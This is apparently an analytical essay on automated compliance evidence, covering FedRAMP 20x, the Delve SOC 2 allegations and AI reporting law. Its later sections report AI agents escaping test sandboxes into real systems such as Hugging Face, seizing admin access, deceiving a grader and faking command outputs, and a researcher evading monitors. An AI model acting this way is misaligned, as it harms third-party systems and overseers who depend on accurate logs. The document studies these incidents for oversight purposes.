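Many of these examples involve people entering or reporting numbers, so they could equally support replacing people with software. The best evidence for doing so also comes from China. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after cities automated their monitoring. Reported concentrations of coarse particles rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. *Replication* (Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney, 2024) reproduced the result. A separate measure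 of particles in the air showed no such jump in the full sample, so the air had probably not become dirtier and the earlier reports had been too low.

Automation made it harder to falsify a reading after the measurement, so some officials interfered with the measurement itself. Fisman and colleagues describe people spraying water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an who stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The officials sometimes removed the material when the readings became suspiciously low.

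Changes in scoring are easier to trace in generated safety documents than in handwritten ones, because a company can keep every version of its generator's rules, while a nurse who marks a doubtful chart green leaves no record of the decision. An auditor can apply last year's rules to this year's telemetry and calculate how much of a reported improvement came from changing the rules. This comparison would expose the new $2,000 limit for high-severity incidents but not a cut in logging, because both sets of rules would be applied to the same incomplete data.

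## Automated security compliance: FedRAMP 20x and the Delve allegations

Continuous auditing means testing a company's records or safeguards every few hours or days, usually with software, instead of once a year. It needs machine-readable controls, which are safeguards described precisely enough for a program to check. For example, a program can check that no database accepts connections from the open internet, but "databases are well protected" is too vague to check. Continuous auditing is easier for cloud software companies than for most others because they already store the settings of their servers, firewalls and user accounts as data. The official US definition of continuous monitoring, reprinted in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, is ongoing awareness of threats and incidents "to support agency risk management decisions", so checks that inform no decision would not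 meet it.

The US government now certifies some cloud services partly on the basis of documents generated from system telemetry. Delve, a startup, sold automated compliance. An anonymous customer has accused it of producing security reports whose conclusions came from a template.

### Key Security Indicators

Companies usually have to go through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to sell cloud services to US federal agencies. Under the older route, Rev5, a company describes its safeguards in a written system security plan. FedRAMP announced a second route, 20x, in March 2025. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* explains that 20x replaces hundreds of written descriptions with Key Security Indicators. Each indicator is a short statement about the service's security that the provider has to support with evidence, much of it collected by software.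 In the second pilot, providers had to automate the checks for at least 70% of the indicators.

In a preview of the current rules, FedRAMP (2026) cut the number of indicators from 60 to 46 and warned that more than 150 other rules apply. It also rewrote most indicators as outcomes instead of instructions. For example, "Securely manage the lifecycle and privileges" of accounts became a statement that these "are securely managed".

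This changed the wording of the requirements more than the evidence they call for. One entry in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) reads, in full, "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited." Another concerns whether the provider persistently reviews its executives' support for security. Unlike safety performance indicators, most Key Security Indicators have no measured quantity or threshold. They are closer to the claims in a safety case, and each provider decides how to measure them. A provider can choose checks that suit its system, but it can also choose checks it expects to pass, and Goodhart's law applies to those as much as to any other target.

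### From a firewall setting to a shared status

Suppose the refund company wants to sell its customer-service agent to a federal agency. It applies at Class C, the level for common business services. One indicator, Restricting Network Traffic, asks whether its machines are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". The company decides that its databases should accept connections only from its own servers. On 3 December, its cloud settings include this line:

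> orders-db-07 | port 5432 | allowed sources: 0.0.0.0/0

The last part stands for every address on the internet, so anyone can try to log in to this database. Perhaps an engineer opened it for a test and forgot to close it.

Every night, a script fetches the company's list of databases, reads the allowed sources for each one, and fails any that accept outside connections. This time it finds 41 databases and fails one. The result goes into the company's Security Decision Record, which takes the place of the system security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires one version that people can read and another in JSON, a format for software. For each indicator, the company has to explain its measures and show that they work. At Class C it also has to supply daily results for up to a year, where it has them. The entry might read:

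> Restricting Network Traffic, 3 December 2026. Databases closed to the internet: 40 of 41. Status: failed. Last 30 days: passed on 29, failed on 1.

An agency that uses the service can see this and ask what happened. If the database had been open for one week in December, a yearly assessment would probably have missed it.

The script shows only that the settings are right, which may not be enough. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses the example of a firewall to distinguish verification, which shows that the rules are in place, from validation, which shows that they block traffic. Outsiders could still reach the database through a forgotten second route even if every setting the script reads is correct. The company could also try to connect from outside every night, much as it tests the refund block with a dummy order.

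The script also checks only the databases on its list. If an engineer had created a 42nd under a separate account, the record would show 41 out of 41 once somebody repaired orders-db-07. Another indicator calls for providers to generate their inventories automatically from authoritative sources. An inventory built this way would include the missing database only if those sources covered the separate account.

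A third way to get a clean result is to write an exception into the code. Engineers might tell the script to ignore any database labeled "temporary" because those kept raising alarms. An assessor who reads the script can see that exception, but a federal official who reads only "41 of 41" cannot.

### What changed in June 2026

In June 2026, FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules replaced the rules it had written for the pilots. Class B replaced the pilots' Low level, and Class C replaced Moderate.

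| | Pilot rules | Rules of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Every 7 days at Low, every 3 at Moderate | Every 7 days at Class B, every 3 at Class C |
| Failed checks | Count as vulnerabilities, and so do failures of the checking process | Same, and out-of-date statements in the record count too |
| Screenshots | Assessors may not rely on them, except to judge the process that makes them | A note tells assessors not to "simply review documentation or screenshots" |
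| Coverage | Assessors must examine whether the checks cover every listed resource | The assessor rules have no separate clause, but the provider must show that its automation is accurate and sufficient |
| Overall recommendation | Forbidden | The assessor rules no longer contain the ban, and require an overall summary that includes failures and disputes |

Checks at these intervals can miss short-lived problems. If an engineer leaves a database open for a single day, a check every three days has a one-in-three chance of catching it, and a weekly check has a one-in-seven chance. Class A, the entry level, recommends a monthly check but doesn't require one. These are minimums, though, and a company that has already written the script can run it every night at almost no extra cost.

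Counting a broken check as a vulnerability is a good rule for anyone who generates documents. A script that printed "pass" after its data feed stopped would violate it. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) treats stale documentation as a vulnerability too. If the record describes a firewall that engineers removed last month, the provider has to find and fix the statement as it would any other flaw. FedRAMP also strongly discourages providers from letting a separate compliance department run its own checks for FedRAMP's benefit, unless the department takes its data directly from the people who maintain the service. Otherwise, the department could produce a clean record that doesn't match the actual system.

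The same rules set targets for repairs. At Class C, if attackers can reach a flaw from the internet and are likely to exploit it, the provider should reduce the danger within two days if the potential harm to agencies is rated at the highest level, or four days if it is rated one level lower. These periods start when the provider evaluates the flaw, so a slow evaluation or a low rating gives the provider more time. The refund company could meet every target for orders-db-07 by deciding that the order history isn't very sensitive. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

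The pilot was stricter about evidence. It banned assessors from relying on screenshots and "configuration dumps", while the new rules mention screenshots only in an explanatory note. Under that note, assessors should also review the measures at a technical level and read the underlying code where appropriate. An assessor who did so would find the exception for temporary databases.

The ban on an overall recommendation also had a purpose during the pilots, when FedRAMP wanted findings from the assessor and kept the final decision for itself. A busy official may not read past "recommended for approval" at the top of a report. An official could also read only the new summary, but the assessor has to list failures and disputes in it, which makes it harder to report only good news.

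### What the pilots produced

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025. FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and finished reviewing 13, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. It had granted 12 authorizations by the end of September, according to its timeline. FedRAMP (2025) pointed out in a blog post that 26 was more than its old authorization board had processed in its last four years. That comparison makes the pilot look better than it should, because it sets companies entering a pilot against companies that had completed a full review, but the submissions do show real demand.

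The largest group of applicants sold compliance software. FedRAMP described the submissions as ranging from "extremely high quality implementations to those that are terribly confusing". It also concluded that assessors would have to abandon the traditional audit, in which they check one control at a time against a minimum.

The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, tested the indicators at the Moderate level. FedRAMP (2026) reports that it received 14 qualifying submissions, authorized the first group on 6 March and authorized six more services by 27 April. Reviews went faster when providers stated clearly what would make a check fail, and when assessors had read the code behind the checks. Results collected over time gave users more confidence than a single result did. FedRAMP also credited the approach with freeing security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance and performative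 security".

According to the "Vibes" section of the same recap, assessors liked the collaboration but didn't know how deeply to test or how much of each system to cover. I would take this more seriously than the heading suggests. One assessor might read the database script, search the company's cloud bills for databases missing from its list, and try to connect to a few. Another might only read the script. Both could report that the indicator works, and an agency comparing the two services would not know that one had been tested much more thoroughly.

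FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. Classes B and C opened to applicants on 31 August, according to Schellman (2026), a firm that assesses cloud providers. On 3 November, Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (2026) reported that the search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full Class C certification. By then there were also seven Class A certifications, as well as 12 Class B and about 14 Class C certifications from the pilots, including one for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nearly 100 more products had started the process. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), so 20x will then be the only way for new services to get certified.

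### Has anyone measured security?

FedRAMP's recap of the first pilot credits the indicators with "improving confidence and overall security". It gives no figures for breaches, dangerous settings found, or how long those settings stayed in place. The second recap covers submissions, faster reviews and participants' opinions. According to a blog post that Will quotes, FedRAMP also lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot services. The published record therefore supports the claim that 20x is popular and can be quick, but it leaves open whether 20x makes government data safer.

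Breaches would be a slow way to answer it. The certifications Will counted come to about 34. Suppose each service has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance that all 34 get through the year without one is

0.98^34 ≈ 50%

If 20x halved the risk to 1%, the chance of a clean year would rise to 71%. A clean year would be unsurprising either way, and by the rule of three it would show only that the annual risk is probably below about 9%.

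Comparing 20x with Rev5 would be difficult even with more services. Companies that volunteered for the pilots probably had better automation than average before they applied, so a lower breach rate might reflect who joined rather than the effect of 20x. Reporting will also change, because the new rules shorten the notification deadline for some incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Services that report sooner may also report more incidents.

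How long dangerous settings stay in place would be a better measure, because open databases are far more common than breaches. FedRAMP will soon be able to calculate this from the daily results that Class C providers must supply. Because the providers' own scripts produce those results, FedRAMP would need to check a sample by scanning the services from outside. Otherwise, providers could improve the figure most quickly by labeling more databases "temporary".

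### SOC 2 reports

Private companies that buy cloud software usually want some assurance that the seller will protect their data, and in the US they commonly ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, sets the standard, and only an independent accounting firm can issue the report. A Type I report assesses whether the seller's controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

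The seller writes part of the report, including the description of its own system, and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor has to choose the tests, examine the evidence, and write the results and the opinion. If the seller, or a software company working for the seller, also wrote the opinion, the report would no longer be an independent check on the seller, even if an accountant signed it.

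Some controls can't be tested in every period. If a company promises to investigate security incidents and has none for three months, the auditor can't observe an investigation. Auditors usually report no exceptions and state that no incident occurred. This convention is sensible, but it means that honest reports often contain the phrase "no incidents", which would also look natural in a template.

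### The allegations against Delve

Two students dropped out of MIT in 2023 to found Delve, which sells software for passing SOC 2 and similar audits. The company reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous customer writing as deepdelver accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them (*Delve*, 2026). Delve denies wrongdoing.

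The accusation rests largely on a spreadsheet that linked to clients' draft reports and that Delve had accidentally left public. deepdelver analyzed 575 leaked files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports. An identical sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of those reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492.

According to deepdelver, some clients' draft reports already contained the auditor's tests, the results and a favorable opinion before the clients had supplied a description of their company, a network diagram or a signature. Someone had also entered the letter "g" as the company's name, website and email address in one row of the spreadsheet, apparently as a test, and that row had produced a report that included an "Independent Service Auditor's Report". If the account is accurate, this report is significant because it shows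 that the template contained an auditor's opinion. The odd name proves little, since a test of the template would naturally print it.

All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the handling of security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing each time. Each report also stated that the client had made no significant changes to staff roles and had lost no customers. For a control about buying cybersecurity insurance, every report gave a result about cybersecurity incidents.

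deepdelver describes the software from a customer's side as well. Before the company had done any work, Delve offered it a public "trust page" listing its security measures. The list didn't change after the company finished the process, and deepdelver says more than half of the measures on it never existed. This fits the definition of theater almost word for word. The software also supplied ten default risks, minutes of board meetings that had not happened, and three ready-made security incidents for a simulation. Many of its connections to other systems, which were supposed to monitor the company continuously, turned out to be forms for uploading screenshots.

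False statements could also spread from one document to the next. When a potential buyer sent a security questionnaire, Delve's AI answered about 70% of the questions. At deepdelver's company, the AI drew on policies that the company had adopted unedited, knowing they were inaccurate. The answers therefore described a 200-hour penetration test (a paid attempt to break in) that nobody had carried out. An AI model can summarize its sources faithfully and still mislead the buyer if the sources are false.

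If these claims are true, Delve's reports had very little to do with telemetry. The case would show that readers can't tell from a report whether a system produced it, but not how well software can document a running system. Some of the customers who compared notes had been through audits before and noticed how little work this one required. First-time customers had less experience to judge by, much like the owner of Purolea with her AI-written procedures.

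### Delve's answer

Before deepdelver's article appeared, someone emailed hundreds of Delve's clients about the leak. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that the email was AI-generated and contained "falsified claims". He acknowledged that human error had made a document public, but said the linked reports were drafts and assured clients that the validity of their audits was unaffected.

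On 20 March, Delve published a longer response. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, the company argued that reports are bound to overlap because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. Delve called its templates "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing and finalizing their own material. It also objected to the phrase "fake evidence". "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence,'" the company said in a statement quoted by AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*.

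Delve has a point about the overlap. Hundreds of small software companies with similar cloud services could reasonably use the same controls and describe them in the same words, so the 493 matching sentences are weak evidence of misconduct.

Identical test results are harder to explain. deepdelver compared one client's draft with its final report and found that the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature, and says the same is true of the other clients. An auditor might have examined the evidence in every case and agreed with every prewritten result, but a careful auditor should have noticed that the result for insurance was about something else. The leaked drafts can't settle much of this, but the auditors' working papers would, because they should show what evidence each auditor examined and when.

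Both accounts come from interested parties. Delve has its business to protect, and deepdelver is an unhappy customer who admits that their company hid the problem from its own buyers for a while. But deepdelver did publish the files, so other people can repeat the text searches. Y Combinator has since quietly dropped Delve, as The Tech reported in April. That was a private organization's decision, not an official finding of fraud.

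### How surprising are 259 clean reports?

deepdelver concedes that none of the companies may have had a breach. A short calculation shows how plausible that is. If each company independently has a probability *p* of an incident during the period its report covers, the chance that all 259 have none is

(1 − p)^259

| Chance of an incident per company | Chance that all 259 reports are clean |
|---|---|
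| 0.5% | 27% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1 in 590,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in a trillion |

The answer depends heavily on the period each report covers, which deepdelver describes as three months. A 2% chance in three months is nearly 8% a year. If the chance is instead 2% a year, it is only about 0.5% in three months, and 259 clean reports would not be remarkable.

The rate also depends on what "incident" means. If the word covers every employee who clicks on a malicious link, 10% in three months is probably too low, and the clean record is almost impossible to believe. If it covers only confirmed thefts of customer data, 0.5% may be about right.

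Companies may also fail to notice incidents. Suppose 10% of them had an incident, but each had only a 5% chance of detecting it. A given company would then have a 0.5% chance of reporting an incident, which brings the probability of 259 clean reports back up to 27%. These reports would be sincere but almost worthless as evidence of security.

Incidents at different companies may not be independent, either. In an extreme case, every incident would come through one shared supplier with a 2% chance of being breached. A breach would affect all 259 companies at once, so the chance of no incidents at any of them would be 98%. Real companies fall between this case and full independence, because many use the same few cloud platforms but also make their own mistakes.

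The statement that nobody lost a customer looks more suspicious to me than the absence of incidents, because startups often lose customers. Even if each company had only a 5% chance of losing one in three months, the chance that none of the 259 did would be one in 590,000. This is good evidence that the sentence didn't come from 259 separate observations, but it doesn't show who wrote it or whether anyone meant to deceive.

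A buyer who received one of these reports could not have done this calculation, because a single company with no incidents and no lost customers is believable. The pattern appears only across the whole set of reports. FedRAMP is well placed to look for such patterns because it requires every provider's record in a machine-readable format. It could search for results that never change, or for the same explanation under different companies' names.

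### Who checks, who pays and who reads

FedRAMP 20x requires someone other than the provider to check the software that generates its compliance evidence. The provider writes the script that checks its databases, but at Class B or C an outside assessor must examine every indicator at least once a year. In deepdelver's account of Delve, the company that supplied the compliance software also wrote the tests and conclusions, and the auditors signed them. SOC 2's independence rules exist to prevent this, and as written they are as strict as FedRAMP's. If the allegations are true, the difference between the two cases is whether anyone enforced the rules.

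FedRAMP lets assessors advise providers on how to improve their security and their checks, unless this is likely to compromise the assessment. The advice could be valuable, because an assessor who has seen 50 database scripts knows what the refund company's script is missing. But the same assessor may later have to judge a script that follows the advice, and be reluctant to fail it.

In both systems, the company being examined pays the examiner. A cloud provider hires its own assessor from FedRAMP's list of recognized firms, and a software seller hires its own SOC 2 auditor. deepdelver's company bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test included. deepdelver later contacted an auditor linked to Delve's audits, who offered to handle both certifications for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work across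 the two audits. A low price limits how much work an auditor could have done, though it doesn't prove that the auditor did none.

FedRAMP's list of recognized assessors excludes unvetted firms, but a provider can still choose the most lenient firm on it. Assessors are also unsure how deeply to test, which gives a lenient firm plenty of room to test lightly. FedRAMP could try the remedy from the Gujarat trial on a sample of providers by assigning their assessors at random and paying the assessors from a central fund.

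Many recipients of SOC 2 reports don't seem to read them. deepdelver found that quite a few large customers never opened the report or the trust page, and only recorded that the company had them. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and learned more from those two requests than the audit had found in three months. deepdelver's company had no penetration test to show them and lost several sales.

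Even when government reviewers read a product's security documentation and find it inadequate, the product may still be approved. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes FedRAMP's review of a large Microsoft cloud product. For years, Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. In 2024 the reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and could not vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP approved it anyway. Tony Sager, a former computer scientist at the National Security Agency, called the result "security theater".

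The documents in the Microsoft case served their purpose, because reviewers could see from the gaps in them that something was wrong. Daily data from automated checks would have revealed the gaps sooner, but the outcome would have been the same unless officials had been willing to refuse a product from one of the government's largest suppliers.

The public and private systems may also come to depend on each other. FedRAMP proposed a temporary entry-level route for services that had already passed an outside assessment such as SOC 2 Type II, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process*. Under the final rules, a Class A service still has to meet the requirements of an "underlying alternative security framework", but FedRAMP's own form of independent assessment is optional at that level. This spares small companies a second audit, but an agency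 using a Class A service then relies on an auditor the provider hired for another purpose. The proposal would have required providers to hand over the full materials from the outside assessment, so an official worried about copied conclusions could at least compare different providers' test results.

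## What AI law requires and what AI developers publish

FedRAMP requires cloud providers to supply frequent test results in machine-readable form. The main AI laws mostly require developers to report what went wrong and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and none requires anything comparable to FedRAMP's test results. The EU has postponed the rule that would make companies keep automatic logs of high-risk AI systems.

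### Duties in force in December 2026

The EU AI Act puts many of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and must have a plan for monitoring each system after release. Article 73 also requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. The refund agent would probably fall outside these requirements, because customer service isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

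General-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent, come under separate rules. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how their developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to report serious incidents and to give the EU's AI Office a model report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

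California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

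| Duty | In force? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: automatic logs | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products | Data |
| EU AI Act: monitoring plans and incident reports for high-risk systems | Probably little practical effect before the same dates | Data on use and events, judgment about causes |
| Code of Practice: model reports | Yes, for signatories | Judgment, supported by tests |
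| Code of Practice: incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Yes, for signatories | Data on the event, judgment about its cause |
| SB 53: safety frameworks and reports on new models | Yes | Judgment, supported by tests |
| SB 53: incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Data on the event, judgment about its severity |
| RAISE Act: incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Data on the event, judgment about its severity |

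The European Union postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems this summer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, says in its preamble that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, lists the new dates. Article 73 originally had the same deadline, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably matter little until the rules for those systems apply. The amended EU AI Act gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first providers need it.

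Article 73 gives a provider 15 days to report after learning of a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

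Within minutes, a generator could fill in the time, the software version and the number of people affected. But the duty to report depends on whether the system caused the harm, which is a matter of judgment. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the provider learns of the incident, so a provider that takes eight weeks to notice still has the full 15 days to report.

Model reports rely even more on judgment. A developer has to say which risks it considered, how it tested for them and why it finds the result acceptable. Software could keep the test results up to date, but the reasons have to come from people who can defend them.

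### What developers publish about their models

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions, for example, that the system card for its Mythos 5 model included two benchmarks of how well models find unknown software flaws. Such tests show what a model could do before release, but not how often people misuse it afterward or whether the safeguards still work six months later.

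In safety frameworks, developers set out in advance which capabilities call for which safeguards, and in risk reports they argue that the current risk is acceptable. Both depend on expert opinion at the last step. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each frontier model's capabilities, judges whether the safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leaders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note, so both companies also have to argue from evidence to a conclusion.

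Developers publish much less from live monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one of the few outside looks at it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies could have some information left out of the published version, but METR states that nothing it withheld was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Someone outside the companies has therefore seen the material that readers can't and judged whether it matters.

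Monitoring that covers only part of what an agent does can also look stronger than it is. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers, acting in place of an AI model, got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. It adds that also monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, and that this makes doing the same very hard for current models.

### How OpenAI found its incident

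In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests.

Hugging Face reported the break-in first, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI system was responsible but that it didn't know which model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

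According to its technical report, OpenAI had already seen several warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and told its manufacturer about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

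The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI's next useful alert came on 19 July and concerned activity that had played no part in the break-in. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own incident. Each company had part of the evidence, and they established the connection by comparing records. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July.

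This was 24 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation. In the terms used for the refund agent, coverage and detection had both worked at least once by the end of June, but triage failed. Better telemetry might not have helped, because staff had correctly identified the source of the activity and decided to let it continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. A generator could have put the May observation next to the June alert, which might have made the pattern easier to see.

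### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic had no alert. It began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all such tests that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Anthropic told the three organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

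The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them either. In the most serious case, a model had opened a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic already had the records, but it searched them for the problem only after another company's disclosure. It acknowledges that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough reading of transcripts and network logs, would have helped it find the problem sooner. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. At ten minutes per run, that review would take a person about 12 years of full-time work. Software presumably did most of the reading, which is good evidence that automated review of telemetry can find real dangers.

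On 5 August, OpenAI and the UK government's AI safety institute both disclosed further cases, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that the British tests involved agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Publishing an incident report can therefore help people at other companies find dangers of their own, even if it comes too late for the first victim.

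### What reached the public record

OpenAI issued its first announcement within a day of making the connection and published its full technical report about five weeks later. In the report, OpenAI gives a timeline with many events recorded to the minute and admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Companies have sometimes disclosed much less. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft never published a report on its Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in February 2023, although an account of the company's technical and management decisions would have helped other researchers.

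OpenAI also let METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research study the agents' behavior. Three researchers worked at its offices for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the limits they had agreed with OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They were not paid and did not assess the safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. The decision of 27 June was therefore outside their remit on two counts, and outsiders have only OpenAI's account of it.

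The agents tried to falsify some of the records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though all of those the researchers saw were tests that were easy to notice. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors use. A log can accurately record a false output, so both statements can be true. The agents changed some other records they could reach, but the researchers found no successful edit to the source of the transcripts. Keeping the main log where an agent can't alter it seems to have worked in this case.

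Anthropic said in its July post that it was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. It promised to publish one transcript with light redactions and said it couldn't release more for now without exposing the affected organizations.

Public databases also document AI incidents, and some of their text is written by software. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, has a summary labeled "AI generated". The summary mentions a temporary halt in AI training. In its July post, Anthropic says that it stopped its hacking tests and doesn't mention training. The summary may draw on a later announcement, but a reader would have to find that announcement to confirm this.

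METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, got out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and study their training data. Such investigations would avoid some of the limits on the Hugging Face review.

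The published figures help, but none of them gives the detection rate of a monitoring system in normal use:

| Published figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Anthropic found six runs that reached real systems among 141,006 | How many such runs the review missed |
| OpenAI aims to monitor every task in which a model can use tools | What share it monitors now |
| OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor noticing a problem | How often it succeeds, and how long the monitor takes to notice |
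| OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | How many false alarms it raises, and whether it would catch a different kind of incident |
| More than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified outputs | How common this is in an ordinary week |
| METR has documented 44 incidents | How many others nobody noticed, and out of how many tasks |

OpenAI's claim about its current monitoring deserves particular caution. The company made this claim after studying the incident in detail, so it knew what the monitor needed to find. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they didn't do in June.

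### Whether the law required a report

Probably none of these laws obliged either company to report what happened. The EU AI Act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, and its Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and a regulator could argue that this was enough to require a report.

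SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Using deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the automated grader in a test of hacking ability, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts.

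Some proposed rules might miss such cases too. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, cites the break-in as an example of the danger. Yet it would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test when they broke into computers that were not part of it. The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face's announcement, which may explain the mismatch. Exempting tests makes sense when all the effects stay inside the test, but it would be better to end the exemption as soon as a model reaches someone else's system.

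### Secrecy, privacy and liability

Regulators want incident reports partly because one company can't see a pattern that spans many companies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns and a way to make providers take responsibility. Casper and colleagues go further and argue that AI regulation should first aim to help people discover and study risks. Their argument is supported by the events of July, when one disclosure led Anthropic to find problems that had been in its logs since April.

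Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A report that describes an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, and a transcript may contain a victim's passwords. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. This seems a fair compromise if officials sometimes ask to see the full version.

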